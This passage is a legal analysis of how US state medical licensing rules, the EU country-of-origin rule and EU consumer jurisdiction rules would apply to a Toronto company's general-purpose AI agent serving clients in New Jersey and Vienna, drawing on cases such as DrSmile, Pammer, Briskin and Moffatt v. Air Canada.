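A ban is easy to understand, and a supplier can comply by switching a function off. But it gives the supplier of a good product no way to earn permission. An agreement like Utah's lets a state observe whether a product in use helps or harms people. But the state needs officials who can supervise software, and the agreement covers only the companies that sign.

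Other states have aimed at the claim to be a professional, or at the disclaimers that companies rely on:

- Delaware passed a law in 2026 that prohibits a "nonhuman entity" from using titles such as "doctor" or "registered nurse". It also bars any such entity from getting a medical licence or practising medicine in the state.
- New York's Senate passed a bill in May 2026 under which a chatbot's operator could not escape liability by telling users that they are talking to a machine. The state's attorney general could seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. As Dechert notes, the Senate removed an earlier provision that would have let users sue, and the bill then went to the Assembly.

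Delaware's law makes clear that medical licensing applies to software, while Pennsylvania has to argue this from an old statute. Delaware's law also rules out the most natural request a supplier could make, which is to let its agent take the licensing exam.

### Why a Utah exemption stops at the state line

If the Toronto company obtained an agreement like ElizaChat's for its own agent, Utah would promise to relax its own rules, but its officials could not waive another state's statute. Under the client-location rule, the agreement would protect the company only while its client is in Utah. If he flew to Newark and continued the conversation there, New Jersey's rules would apply to the rest of it.

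The Third Circuit's decision makes this hard to challenge. MacDonald had a full Massachusetts licence, and the states' standards were much the same. She and Gardner asked the court to make New Jersey accept their home licences for advice by video, and it refused. A company whose agent has only a supervised exemption would be asking New Jersey to accept much less than a full licence.

The Interstate Medical Licensure Compact does not fill the gap either, because a doctor still needs a separate New Jersey licence. The Compact speeds up her application by letting the state of her main licence vouch for her. An AI agent has no main licence, so no state could vouch for it in this way.

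States could agree to recognise one another's AI exemptions, much as they agreed on the compact. They have made only a tentative start on common rules. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license doctors, set up a group in May 2026 to draft model guidelines on AI in medicine. Congress could also replace the states' rules with a federal one. In an executive order of December 2025, President Trump asked for such a proposal and told the Justice Department to challenge some state AI laws, but the order itself displaces none of them.

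### Three answers to the client in New Jersey

Suppose the New Jersey client has kidney disease, takes tablets for high blood pressure and asks the Toronto company's agent about a painkiller. Whether the company needs a licence depends on how the agent answers.

| What the agent gives | Example | Likely position in New Jersey |
|---|---|---|
| General information | The maximum daily dose printed on the packet | No licence needed |
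| Professional advice | A dose worked out from the client's age, kidney results and other medicines | Probably the practice of medicine, so only a licensed person may give it |
| A claimed licence | The same dose, with the statement that a New Jersey physician is giving it | Hardest to defend, because the statement is false |

General information is the safest thing for an agent to provide. Hardiman stressed that people without a licence can take part in public discussion of medicine but may not diagnose or advise individual patients. Newspapers, pharmacy websites and relatives depend on that distinction, and an agent that repeats what is on a medicine's packet is likewise giving general information.

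Choosing a dose for an individual client exposes the company to the greatest risk. New Jersey defines medical practice broadly enough to cover diagnosing, treating or prescribing "by any means or methods". Its courts have applied similar language to people outside the medical profession, including a food store owner who, in a 1943 case, practised medicine without a licence by diagnosing people's supposed ailments and giving an opinion on the cause. The company could borrow OpenAI's argument and say that the client was only using a tool to look after himself. That argument might work if the agent had found him a published dosing table, but it is less convincing when the agent has chosen the dose and the company sells that service for €30 a month.

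A false claim to be a physician would remove most of the company's defences. Pennsylvania's statute prohibits the claim directly, and in New Jersey it would be strong evidence that the company was offering medical treatment. It would also look like fraud to a judge, regardless of any questions about AI.

An agent can cross the line from information to advice more easily than a website can. Cooley contrasts a chatbot that offers generic tips on stress with one that asks about symptoms, suggests a diagnosis or recommends treatment. A general-purpose agent may have access to the client's prescriptions in his email and his clinic appointments in his calendar, so it can tailor its answer to him even when he asks a general question. The company would have to stop the agent from using this personal data, or treat every health answer as potential advice.

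Federal law adds a check that is the same in every state. The US Food and Drug Administration regulates software as a medical device if it is intended for diagnosis or treatment. The agency judges intent from the software's design, advertising and output, so calling the agent a general assistant in the company's terms would not be enough to avoid regulation.

If the company wants its agent to answer the question about the dose, the most reliable option is to have a doctor with a New Jersey licence review the answer before the client sees it. An Ontario licence would not be enough, for the same reason that MacDonald's Massachusetts licence was not. At €30 a month, few suppliers could pay for such a review, so most will probably limit the agent to general information and offer to book an appointment with someone nearby.

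## The European rule that the provider's home country regulates

A doctor in Munich who advises a patient in Vienna by video follows German professional rules and needs no Austrian licence. In the United States, the patient's location would determine which rules apply. The European Union's country-of-origin rule leaves regulation to the supplier's home country. For online services, the rule is in Article 3 of the E-Commerce Directive. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed, in a dispute over dental braces, that it also covers remote medical care.

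### What Article 3 covers

Article 3 requires the home country to make online suppliers established there comply with its law, even if all their clients live elsewhere. If that country is Ireland, Austria may not restrict those suppliers' services for reasons within the "coordinated field", which covers most rules on starting and running an online service, including those on qualifications, authorisation, quality, advertising and liability. The field includes rules that were not written for online services, so a medical licensing law that predates the internet is as much a restriction as a new law on chatbots.

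According to the preamble, each country's regulator supervises the services based there and must protect all EU citizens, not only its own country's. In return, a provider follows one country's rules instead of twenty-seven.

Article 4 also bars member states from requiring prior authorisation aimed only at online services. Ireland, for example, could not require a licence only from online health assistants, but it could hold them to a medical licensing law that applies to everyone.

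The rule leaves out several things that a general-purpose agent might do in an ordinary week. Suppose an Irish supplier's agent acts for a client in Vienna:

| What the agent does | Does the country-of-origin rule cover it? |
|---|---|
| Gives her advice in a chat | Yes |
| Shows her advertising for the supplier's other services | Yes |
| Has tablets delivered to her door | Not the delivery or the distribution of the medicine |
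| Sends marketing emails to strangers on its supplier's behalf | Not the question of whether such emails are allowed |
| Copies a protected photograph | No, because copyright is outside the rule |
| Represents her in court | No |
| Places a bet for her | No |

The directive also does not cover tax, data protection or cartel law. Article 3 does not apply to obligations in consumer contracts, so an Irish supplier cannot use its home law to deprive a Viennese consumer of mandatory protection under Austrian contract law.

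### Uber, Airbnb and the test for a digital service

Article 3 protects only "information society services", which are normally provided for payment, at a distance, by electronic means and at the individual request of the recipient. EU law lists some services that fall outside this definition, including medical consultations by telephone or fax, which are excluded because no system processes or stores the data. That exclusion should not cover an agent that speaks, since software processes every word. The drafters also excluded medical advice that requires a physical examination.

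Online services that arrange something physical are harder to classify. In *Uber Spain* (case C-434/15, decided in 2017), a taxi drivers' association in Barcelona complained that Uber's drivers lacked taxi licences. Uber answered that it only ran an app connecting drivers with passengers. The Court of Justice held that the app was an inseparable part of a transport service, so the E-Commerce Directive did not apply. It reasoned that non-professional drivers would not have offered these rides without the app, and that Uber decisively influenced the conditions of the service. Uber set the maximum fare, collected the money, checked the cars and could exclude drivers.

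In *Airbnb Ireland* (C-390/18, 2019), the Court reached the opposite conclusion. A French association of accommodation businesses argued that Airbnb acted as an estate agent without the professional card French law requires. The Court reasoned that hosts and guests had many other ways to find each other, that Airbnb did not set or cap the rents, and that listing properties was a service separate from letting them. It held that Airbnb's service was digital and that Article 3 protected it.

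An agent that finds a freelancer when a client asks is closer to Airbnb. The freelancer could have found work elsewhere, and the supplier does not fix the fee or discipline him afterwards. If the same supplier launched a home-cleaning service and chose the cleaners, set their pay and dropped those with poor ratings, that service would look much more like Uber and would lose the protection of Article 3. An agent that picks the freelancer itself and bargains over the €300 falls between the two. A court would have to decide whether the agent was exercising the client's choice or the supplier's control, which is the attribution problem again. Advice on a medicine dose is easier to classify, because the software produces and delivers all of it.

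### How another country can still step in

Austria does not lose all power over an Irish supplier. Article 3(4) lets it restrict a particular online service if it meets all of these conditions:

- The restriction is necessary for public policy, public health, public security or the protection of consumers.
- The service harms one of those interests or poses "a serious and grave risk" to it, and the restriction is proportionate.
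- Austria has asked Ireland to act, and Ireland has done nothing or too little.
- Austria has told Ireland and the European Commission what it intends to do.

In urgent cases Austria can act first and explain as soon as possible afterwards. The Commission then examines the measure and can ask Austria to withdraw it.

Procedure decided the outcome for Airbnb, because France had never notified Ireland or the Commission that it meant to apply its estate agents' law to the company. The Court held that Airbnb could use that failure as a defence in criminal proceedings, and that France had to give notice even though its law was older than the directive.

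*Google Ireland* (C-376/22, 2023) narrowed the exception further. An Austrian law of 2021 required large communication platforms, wherever established, to set up procedures for handling reports of illegal content. The Irish companies of Google, Meta and TikTok challenged it. The Court held that Article 3(4) permits measures against a given service but not general rules for a whole category of services. If each country could pass such rules, suppliers would again face the laws of every country where they had users.

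Austria therefore could not copy Delaware's ban on AI systems that practise medicine and enforce it against every agent supplied from Ireland. It would have to act against each supplier separately, which is reasonable for a few large platforms but much harder if a hundred small suppliers are giving dangerous advice. Article 3 restricts only the member states, however, so the EU can still make general rules, as it has in the AI Act.

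### DrSmile and a treatment in two countries

The DrSmile case (C-115/24) concerned transparent braces, known as aligners, sold online under that brand. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a German company advertised the aligners, made the contract with the patient and arranged the treatment. An Austrian partner dentist took the patient's medical history, held the first consultation, scanned the jaw in 3D and did any necessary preparatory work on the teeth. She sent the scans to Germany, where the clinic planned the treatment and followed its progress through an app. The patient had no contract with the dentist.

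The German clinic had permission to practise in Germany but not in Austria. The Austrian Dental Chamber, which represents the country's dentists by law, sued the dentist rather than the clinic. It asked for an order stopping the dentist from helping a foreign company to practise dentistry in Austria without a licence. The Austrian Supreme Court referred the case to the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg in January 2024.

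Much depended on Directive 2011/24, the EU's law on patients' rights in cross-border healthcare. It requires healthcare to follow the law of the country of treatment, which is normally where the patient receives it. But the directive treats telemedicine as taking place where the healthcare provider is established. This is a legal fiction, something the law assumes for its own purposes whether or not it is true. Even if the patient never leaves Vienna, her dental treatment legally takes place in Germany.

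The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment of 11 September 2025 settled four points:

- Telemedicine means care that a provider in one member state gives a patient from another wholly at a distance, through information and communication technology.
- The fiction applies to everything the patients' rights directive regulates, and not only to the reimbursement of costs.
- Under that directive and Article 3 of the E-Commerce Directive together, a telemedicine provider must follow the law of the country where it is established.
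- The EU rule that subjects a visiting professional to local professional rules applies only if she travels. A clinic that stays in Germany and engages an Austrian dentist has not travelled.

Because the fiction departs from the ordinary rule, the Court read it narrowly. It looked at each act separately instead of asking whether the aligner treatment as a whole was mostly remote. Austrian law therefore governed the scan and the preparatory work on the teeth, and German law governed the plan and the monitoring.

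This makes the rule fairly easy to apply, since one can usually tell whether two people were in the same room. But splitting the treatment creates a medical difficulty, because the plan depends on the quality of the scan, and a dentist who follows Austrian standards may be working for a clinic that follows different ones. The Court could have avoided the split by letting the larger part of a treatment decide which law governs the whole, but suppliers and regulators would then have argued repeatedly over which part was larger.

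On 26 March 2026 Austria's supreme court, the Oberster Gerichtshof (2026), applied the judgment to another partner dentist. Courts in Graz had ordered him in 2023 to stop working with the German clinic, and the supreme court set the order aside. It treated the dentist as the healthcare provider for the work he did in person, even though the patient may have had no contract with him. The clinic was the provider only for the remote part, to which Austrian rules do not apply. In a parallel case on the same day, the court lifted a similar order from a Klagenfurt court.

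These decisions are a little narrower than the result suggests. The chamber had sued under unfair competition law, so the judges had to decide only whether the dentist had good grounds for believing the arrangement was lawful, and they found that he did. They did not have to rule definitively that Austria's reservation of dental work to licensed dentists can never apply to a foreign clinic.

### Choosing the laxest state

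The obvious objection is that a company can set up in whichever member state regulates it least and serve the whole EU from there. The Austrian dentist still has to practise in person, while the remote clinic she competes with does not. If patients cannot tell the difference, Austrian patients suffer the injuries and Austrian dentists lose business. Austria's regulator may struggle to persuade a foreign regulator to spend money on protecting Austrians.

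According to the directive's preamble, a member state may act against a supplier that chose its place of establishment to evade that state's laws, but only if the supplier directs all or most of its activity to that state. A company that serves all of Europe from Dublin would not meet that condition, whatever its motives.

A second objection concerns injured patients. If the aligners damage someone's teeth, the Austrian dentist can blame the plan and the German clinic can blame the scan, each citing a different country's professional standards. The patient has to find out which step went wrong before she knows whose standards to cite. The country-of-origin rule decides who regulates and does not itself select the court or the law for her claim, so her difficulty is more a problem of proof and cost than a gap in the law. For someone with an ordinary injury, though, the cost may be enough to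 prevent a claim.

Supporters of the rule reply that without it, Europe would have separate medical markets. Joanne Ellis of the law firm Pinsent Masons expects the judgment to let providers work across borders with fewer regulatory hurdles, "which will foster innovation and competition". Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, sees more legal certainty for digital health platforms. Patients gain too, since the boy in New Jersey with a rare cancer could have consulted his Boston specialist by video without difficulty if they had been in Vienna and Munich.

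For doctors and dentists the reply is convincing, mainly because EU law already sets minimum training for both professions. Austria can rely on a German dentist's licence because it knows roughly what she had to learn to get it. The member states have agreed no such minimum for an AI agent's medical competence, so there is much less basis for the trust behind the rule. An early draft of the European Health Data Space Regulation contained a telemedicine article that leaned towards the patient's country, but EU lawmakers dropped it, which left the Court to work with older texts.

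### Advertising a remote doctor in Germany

The next test is case C-265/26, in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice has asked the Court of Justice how far a country may ban advertisements for remote treatment by doctors in another member state. Taylor Wessing's *Request for a preliminary ruling by Federal Court of Justice* (2026) describes a company based in Germany that runs a platform offering diagnosis and treatment for conditions such as hair loss, acne and erectile dysfunction. For erectile dysfunction, the patient fills in an online questionnaire about his health, a doctor in Ireland reads the answers and issues a prescription, and a mail-order pharmacy sends the medicine. The doctor and the patient never meet, speak or see each other by video.

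Section 9 of the German Drug Advertising Act prohibits advertising for remote treatment, except where recognised professional standards do not require personal contact with the patient. An association that represents doctors and clinics sued the platform. A Munich court dismissed the claim, but the appeal court allowed it, reasoning that erectile dysfunction can have psychological causes and generally calls for a personal consultation. The appeal judges considered it irrelevant whether Irish or German professional law would permit the treatment itself.

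The Federal Court of Justice considers the ban a restriction on the freedom to provide services under Article 56 of the EU's main treaty. It wants to know whether protecting public health can justify the restriction. The E-Commerce Directive offers the platform little help because the advertiser is established in Germany, which makes Germany its home country.

If the Court upholds the ban, a country could let a foreign doctor treat its residents while stopping a local company from telling them about her. That would remove much of the DrSmile judgment's commercial value. The outcome also matters for an AI agent that a local company resells under its own name. The German appeal court held the treatment to local medical standards and found that even a questionnaire that went to a doctor fell short of them, so an agent with no doctor behind it would be harder to defend.

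### When no health professional gives the advice

The DrSmile judgment assumes that the provider is a professional, but an AI agent is not in any professional register. *EuGH C‑115/24* (2025), a note by the Ärztekammer für Wien (the Vienna medical chamber), summarises the judgment as meaning that a person properly authorised to practise at home, for example through entry in a register of doctors, need not also meet the professional rules of the patient's country for purely remote work.

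The patients' rights directive defines healthcare as health services that a health professional provides to patients to assess, maintain or restore their health. Health professionals include doctors, nurses, dentists, midwives and pharmacists, and anyone else whom the law of the country of treatment regards as one. No court has decided whether an agent's advice can be healthcare when no health professional takes part. It probably cannot, because the definition depends on who gives the advice, not on what the advice contains. The rule that treats telemedicine as provided in the supplier's country would then not apply.

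The supplier could still rely on the E-Commerce Directive, which applies even if the provider is not a professional. It covers an agent's advice because the advice is a paid service provided at a distance, by electronic means and on request. Austria's rules on who may practise medicine concern qualifications and authorisation, so they fall within the directive's coordinated field. On this reading, Austria could not apply them to an Irish supplier unless it used the exception in Article 3(4).

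Austria could reasonably reply that the Court relied on both directives together in DrSmile, and that the E-Commerce Directive was not meant to give software without a doctor the same freedom as a doctor whose training meets an EU standard. It could also cite the preamble's exclusion of advice that needs a physical examination, if a careful doctor would have examined the client before choosing a dose.

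The text supports the supplier's argument better, because the directive expressly covers qualifications and makes no general exception for medicine. But a court that accepted the argument would probably give Austria wide discretion under the public health exception. Otherwise, a supplier could reach patients across the EU more easily by removing the doctor from its service.

### The client in Vienna

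The Toronto company is outside the EU, so the E-Commerce Directive does not protect it, and neither does the Court's definition of telemedicine cover it, since that requires a provider in a member state. Austria can therefore apply its own medical law to the advice on the dose, subject to any trade treaty. The Austrian dentists' act reserves a wide range of work to the profession, including examination, treatment and prescribing, and the act on doctors defines medicine just as broadly. A dose that the agent works out for one client would probably fall within that definition. The company is in much the same position as in New Jersey and would have to repeat the analysis in each other member state where it has clients.

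It could try engaging a doctor in Ireland to check each answer remotely. In the DrSmile cases, the provider was the person who treated the patient, regardless of who held the contract. By analogy, the Irish doctor might be the healthcare provider for the advice she approves, and Irish law would then govern her part. No court has tested the analogy, and it would not cover anything the agent told the client before the doctor saw it.

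Ireland would regulate an Irish subsidiary that runs the European service from Dublin and signs the client's contract. If the subsidiary uses an Irish doctor to approve the advice, the DrSmile judgment applies directly. The doctor can serve clients in Vienna, Warsaw and Lisbon on one registration, so her cost is spread over far more subscriptions than a New Jersey doctor's could be. If the agent also sends the client to a laboratory in Vienna for a blood test, Austrian law governs the test and Irish law governs the advice based on it.

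Without a doctor, the subsidiary depends on the untested argument about the E-Commerce Directive. Even if that argument succeeds, the subsidiary would still face medical licensing rules, because Irish law would decide whether software may give such advice at all. If Ireland allowed it under a supervised exemption like the one Utah gave ElizaChat, the exemption would in principle also cover clients in Austria, whereas Utah's applies only within the state.

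Austria could still restrict the service in response to the €4,000 injury. It would first ask the Irish authorities to act against the agent and tell them and the Commission what it planned, though in an emergency it could restrict the service before doing so. A single injury might not show a serious and grave risk, but a pattern of wrong doses would. If no Irish authority had power over medical software that operates without a doctor, Austria could more easily show that Ireland had failed to act.

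Some EU rules apply to both companies. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment, and it applies to products that suppliers outside the EU offer online to people in the EU. If the agent's dosing function is a medical device, it has to meet the same safety requirements whether the client's contract is with the Toronto company or the Dublin one.

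## Consumer contracts and the customer's home protection

Licensing rules determine whether the Toronto company may offer medical advice in Austria, but they do not help a client who wants her money back. She needs a court that will hear her case and a law that gives her a claim. The company's terms choose Toronto courts and Ontario law, but EU law limits the effect of both clauses against consumers. She may sue in her home country, and the choice of Ontario law cannot remove the protection that her own country's law guarantees her.

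Both rules apply only if the trader does business in the consumer's country or directs its activities there. AI agents make this condition harder to apply in two ways. A supplier can offer an agent in nearly every country at once through an app store, and an Austrian consumer's agent can then buy from shops that have never considered selling to Austria.

### Suing in Vienna

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1215/2012* (2012), known as Brussels I bis, determines which EU courts may hear a civil dispute. A claimant must usually sue in the defendant's home country. Article 18 also lets consumers sue in the courts of the place where they live, "regardless of the domicile of the other party". A consumer living in Austria can therefore use her local court to sue a Toronto company, which would otherwise fall mostly under national rules. If the company wants to sue her over unpaid fees, it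 must do so in Austria.

Article 17 applies only if the client made the contract for a purpose outside her trade or profession. The trader must also pursue its activities in her country or direct them there "by any means", and the contract must fall within those activities.

The first condition can exclude people who use a general-purpose agent for both private and business tasks. In *Gruber* (C-464/01, 2005), an Austrian farmer bought roof tiles for a building that was partly his home and partly a farm. The Court of Justice held that such a buyer counts as a consumer only if the business use is negligible. A translator who uses one subscription for her holidays and her invoices could therefore lose the protection of her home court for the whole contract, and the company's logs would record how she had used the agent.

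Under Article 19, the Toronto clause lets the client sue in Toronto, but the company cannot make her do so. A clause can take away a consumer's home court only if she agrees to it after the dispute has arisen, or if both sides live in the same member state when they make the contract and the clause chooses that state's courts. Otherwise, it can only give her additional courts to sue in.

These rules exclude plain transport contracts, such as a flight that her agent books for her, but they would cover a package that combines travel and accommodation at an inclusive price.

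### Keeping Austrian protection under an Ontario contract

If a consumer contract names no law, Article 6 of the European Union's Rome I Regulation applies the law of the country where the consumer habitually lives. The parties may choose another law, but the consumer keeps the protection of any home-country rule that people cannot contract out of. For example, if a consumer living in Austria agrees to Ontario law, Ontario law governs the contract, but she keeps those Austrian protections.

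That minimum is wider than the overriding mandatory provisions of Article 9. Ordinary consumer rules on refunds or faulty services qualify for Article 6 as long as they are compulsory. According to the preamble, the rule is meant to cut the cost of settling small claims. For example, a judge in Vienna can apply Austrian consumer law without the expense of an expert on Ontario law.

The company might rely on an exception in Article 6 for services provided exclusively outside the consumer's country, arguing that its staff are in Toronto and its servers in Ireland. The Court of Justice ruled out most of that argument in 2019 (C-272/18), when it held that the exception does not cover services provided at a distance to a consumer in her own country.

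The clause may also be void. An Austrian consumer association challenged a term in Amazon's conditions that chose Luxembourg law, and in 2016 the Court held that such a standard term is unfair if it leads consumers to think that only the chosen law applies (C-191/15). A clause reading only "Ontario law governs this contract" misleads consumers in the same way. Without a valid choice, Austrian law would govern the whole contract.

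### What counts as directing activities to a country

Neither regulation defines a directed activity. The Court supplied a test in *Pammer and Hotel Alpenhof* (2010), two cases referred to it by Austria's supreme court. Mr Pammer, who lived in Austria, found a freighter voyage on an intermediary's website, booked it with a German company and later wanted money back. Mr Heller, who lived in Germany, booked an Austrian hotel over the internet and left without paying. The hotel sued him in Austria, and he argued that only German courts could hear the claim.

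A trader directs business to a country if, before the contract, its websites and overall activity showed that it was envisaging business with consumers there and was ready to contract with them. The judges held that a website does not meet this test merely because people in that country can open it. EU lawmakers had considered and refused wording that would have made such access enough. They had also refused wording that would have required a trader to target a country "in a substantial way", so a trader can meet the test with a handful of customers.

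Some evidence is nearly conclusive, such as naming the countries a trader serves or paying a search engine to bring in customers from them. Weaker signs may be enough in combination:

- The activity is international by nature, as tourism often is.
- The site gives a telephone number with the international code.
- Its address ends in ".com" or another country's suffix instead of the trader's own.
- It gives directions from other member states.
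- It offers a language or currency other than the trader's own.
- It mentions customers from several countries, for example in reviews.

Giving an email or street address does not show that a trader is targeting customers abroad, because local customers need it too. Using the language or currency of the trader's own country does not show it either. The preamble to Rome I treats language and currency as irrelevant in general, but the Court confined that remark to traders who use their own country's language and currency.

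The customer need not have seen any of this material. In *Emrek* (C-218/12, 2013), a buyer in Germany had heard about a French car dealer from acquaintances. The Court held that Brussels I bis's predecessor required no causal link between the dealer's efforts to attract German customers and the sale. Article 6 of Rome I contains no such requirement either, although the preamble refers to a contract concluded "as a result of" the trader's activities, which suggests a link. The preamble also provides that the two regulations should be read consistently.

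### An agent in an app store

An app store is an intermediary, like the website on which Mr Pammer found his voyage. The Court held that the shipping company was not exempt merely because someone else ran the site. It told the national court to examine how the two businesses were linked, and whether the shipping company knew or should have known about the intermediary's international business. Any supplier knows that a large app store sells abroad, so selling through one is unlikely to protect the Toronto company.

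| Fact about the listing | Likely weight in a Vienna court |
|---|---|
| The supplier selected Austria from the store's list of countries | Strong, because this is close to naming the country |
| The supplier pays for search placement aimed at Austrians | Strong |
| The price is in euros, though the supplier's own currency is the Canadian dollar | A sign, and a better one if the supplier set the price itself |
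| The description is in German | A sign |
| The description quotes users from several EU countries | A sign |
| The page is in English and gives an email address in Toronto | None |
| People in Austria can open the page | None |

The Toronto company charges €30 a month, and pricing in euros already counts against it. If it also had a German-language description or did a little advertising, a court would probably find that it had directed its activities to Austria.

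The hard case is a supplier that ticks "all countries" in an app store and does nothing else. The better view is that this goes further than having a website that Austrians can reach, because the supplier has authorised the store to sell to them, while a website's owner may never have considered them. The supplier can still argue that its app is merely accessible in Austria. The test also covers a trader that directs its business to several member states at once, so selecting Austria along with every other country does not help the supplier. No EU ruling settles the point for app stores.

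The languages an agent can answer in are a poorer guide. A language model answers in German when someone writes to it in German, whether or not the supplier planned for Austrian clients. If that counted as offering another language, every such agent would be directed to almost every country. A German description or a support team in Vienna, by contrast, reflects a decision by the supplier.

The client also has to sue the right company. The European Court of Justice (2023) held in case C-821/21 that the "other party to a contract", whom a consumer may sue at home, is only the person who actually made the contract, not a connected company. If the store only collects the payment and the Toronto company promises the service, she has to sue the Toronto company. If the store sells the subscription in its own name, the store is the other party.

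### The €360 annual fee

Suppose the Vienna client asks the agent during a free trial whether she can change her mind, and it replies that she can cancel at any time and get the whole fee back. She then pays €360 for a year in advance. The company's terms rule out refunds. When she cancels after three months, the company refuses a refund, pointing to Ontario law and the Toronto courts.

If the company directs its business to Austria, the customer can file her claim in Vienna despite the contract's choice of Toronto courts. Austria's compulsory consumer rules also apply despite the contract's choice of Ontario law. Collecting the money from Canada is a separate problem.

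Her simplest claim may be to withdraw from the contract, which doesn't depend on what the agent promised. EU rules that Austria has adopted give a consumer 14 days to withdraw from a contract made at a distance. If the trader never told her about that right, she has another twelve months and owes nothing for the service she has already used. A company that reused its Canadian terms may well have omitted this notice, in which case she would recover the full €360.

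If the company did give the notice, she has to rely on the promise. The best-known decision on this is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which an airline's chatbot misdescribed its bereavement fares. The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It did not accept that the passenger should have checked the chatbot's answer against another page of the same website, because the airline was responsible for both. The principle is that a business is responsible for what its chatbot tells a customer.

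*Moffatt* raised no cross-border issue, since the passenger and the airline were both Canadian and the trip was between Vancouver and Toronto. It therefore gives no guidance on which court or law would apply to the Vienna client, and an Austrian judge need not follow it. But EU law takes a similar approach to responsibility. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, explains that the business that deploys an AI agent is generally responsible for it, and that contracts cannot override compulsory protections. The client could also argue that the answer was cancellation information the company gave before a distance sale, which becomes part of the contract under EU rules.

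If she can prove neither a missing notice nor a promise, her claim depends on a fault in the service, and she will recover less. Suppose the agent worked for three months and then failed for three before she ended the contract. Under the EU's rules on digital services, she would get back €90 for the months when it failed and €180 for the six months she never received, but nothing for the first three.

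The answer changes if the company never directed its business to Austria, for example if it offered the agent only in Canada and she subscribed through a cousin's Canadian account. Article 6 would then leave in place the contract's choice of Ontario law, and Article 18 would not let her sue in Vienna.

### The same claim in New Jersey

American law has no equivalent of Article 18. To hear a suit against an outside company, a state's court must have personal jurisdiction over it, which under the US Constitution requires the company to have purposeful contact with the state. This test protects defendants from unfair suits and applies to all claims, not only consumer claims.

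The Ninth Circuit's *Brandon Briskin v. Shopify, Inc* (2025) is the leading recent decision on online business, and its defendant resembles the Toronto company. Shopify, headquartered in Ottawa, runs payment pages for other companies' web shops. Briskin bought athletic wear on his phone in California in 2019 and paid through a form that did not mention Shopify. He alleges that Shopify put tracking software on his phone and sold profiles built from data collected this way. Shopify replied that it operates everywhere and had not aimed anything at California, where only 8% of its merchants were.

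The court asks whether the company purposefully directed its activities at the state or its residents, whether the claim arises from or relates to those activities, and whether it would be reasonable to make the company defend itself there. The claimant has to establish the first two points, and the company has to show that a suit there would be unreasonable. Shopify won before the trial judge and a panel of three appeal judges, but lost before a larger bench of eleven. The majority relied on Shopify's knowledge that the phone was in California when Shopify installed the software.

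The majority also overruled an earlier requirement that a company treat a state differently from others before that state's courts have power over the company. That rule would have let a business serve all fifty states and escape suit in almost every one. Judge Callahan dissented, finding that Shopify had not expressly aimed its conduct at California. Some internet lawyers criticized the decision, as in a post on Eric Goldman's blog titled *Ninth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Internet Personal Jurisdiction Law*.

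*Briskin* does not bind courts in New Jersey. Bloomberg Law's *Shopify En Banc Loss Opens Courthouse Doors for E-Commerce Cases* notes that it conflicts with the approach of many other federal circuits. One of them is the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey. In *Hasson v. FullStory* (2024), a Pennsylvania man sued in his home state over software that recorded his visit to a website. The Third Circuit found that the software's maker had not expressly aimed its conduct at Pennsylvania, but sent the case back for the trial judge to consider jurisdiction under the traditional test of a company's contacts with a state.

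The US Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement. In 2025 Vermont's highest court allowed the state to sue Meta over Instagram's effects on teenagers, reasoning that Meta had purposefully entered Vermont's social media and advertising market (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Hits Setback as Vermont Court Says Addiction Case Can Go On*, 2025). Meta asked the Supreme Court whether a "forum-agnostic" business model can be enough to allow such a suit (SCOTUSblog, *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Vermont*). The justices declined the case in May 2026 without giving reasons (Whitehurst, *Supreme Court lets Vermont's Meta lawsuit proceed*, 2026). Their refusal lets Vermont's suit proceed but sets no precedent.

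A paying client has a stronger case for jurisdiction than Briskin had. The Toronto company bills its New Jersey client every month and knows where he lives, so even a cautious court could find a purposeful contact with the state. His bigger problem is that he accepted the company's terms, whereas Briskin did not know that Shopify was involved.

American courts generally enforce clauses that choose the court and the governing law, even against consumers. In *Caspi v. Microsoft Network* (1999), New Jersey subscribers sued over their fees, and a New Jersey appeal court held them to a clause that sent disputes to Washington State. A clause naming Toronto is harsher on the American client, and he could argue that it would in effect deny him a remedy, but he starts from a weaker position than the client in Vienna. Most states also respect the parties' choice of law unless it has no reasonable basis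 or offends a fundamental policy of a state with a much greater interest in the dispute. This resembles Rome I, except that the American client has to persuade a judge that the policy is fundamental, while the Viennese client need only show that her home country's rule is compulsory.

Many American suppliers use arbitration clauses to send disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a court. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple objected to a charge of $30.22 on a phone advertised as free. The Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrode a California rule against clauses that stop customers from suing as a group. Few people will arbitrate alone over such a small sum. However, in *Atalese v. U.S. Legal Services Group* (2014), New Jersey's highest court refused to enforce an arbitration clause because it did not explain that the customer was giving up her right to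 go to court. A supplier can avoid that result with clearer drafting.

An arbitration clause would help the Toronto company less in Vienna. Rome I does not cover arbitration agreements, but Austrian procedural law accepts an arbitration agreement with a consumer only if it is made after the dispute has arisen.

### A €900 sofa from a shop that never sought Austrian customers

The Vienna client now asks her agent to find a particular sofa for about €900. It finds one at an Ohio shop that advertises locally, prices in dollars and delivers only within the United States. The agent orders it for delivery to the warehouse of a forwarding company, which ships it to Vienna. The frame is cracked. Under the shop's terms, Ohio law applies and the buyer has seven days to complain, while EU rules would make a seller liable for such defects for two years.

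On these facts, her agent's visit does not give her Austrian protection. The test in *Pammer* is what the trader did, and the judges noted that lawmakers had replaced the older conditions on the consumer's behaviour with conditions "applicable to the trader alone". The agent works for her, so its visit is her conduct, as if she had opened the website herself. The shop only runs a site that people abroad can reach.

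Rome I then treats the sale much like one between businesses. The Ohio clause is valid, and without it Ohio law would still apply because the seller is based there. She might persuade a court that she never agreed to terms that only her agent had seen. That would free her from the seven-day limit, but it would not make Austrian law apply. Unless Austria's own jurisdiction rules let her sue there, for instance because the shop has assets in Austria, she will have to sue in Ohio.

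The answer could be different if the agent was also working for the shop. Suppose the Toronto company earns a commission from retailers that want its agent to recommend them, and the Ohio shop has joined the scheme. The agent then resembles the intermediary in Mr Pammer's case, which acted for the shipping company, and the commission resembles payment to a search engine for customers. If the scheme's terms mentioned clients in Europe, the shop knew or should have known that it might attract some. An Austrian court could then find that the shop had directed its business to Austria, although it never advertised there.

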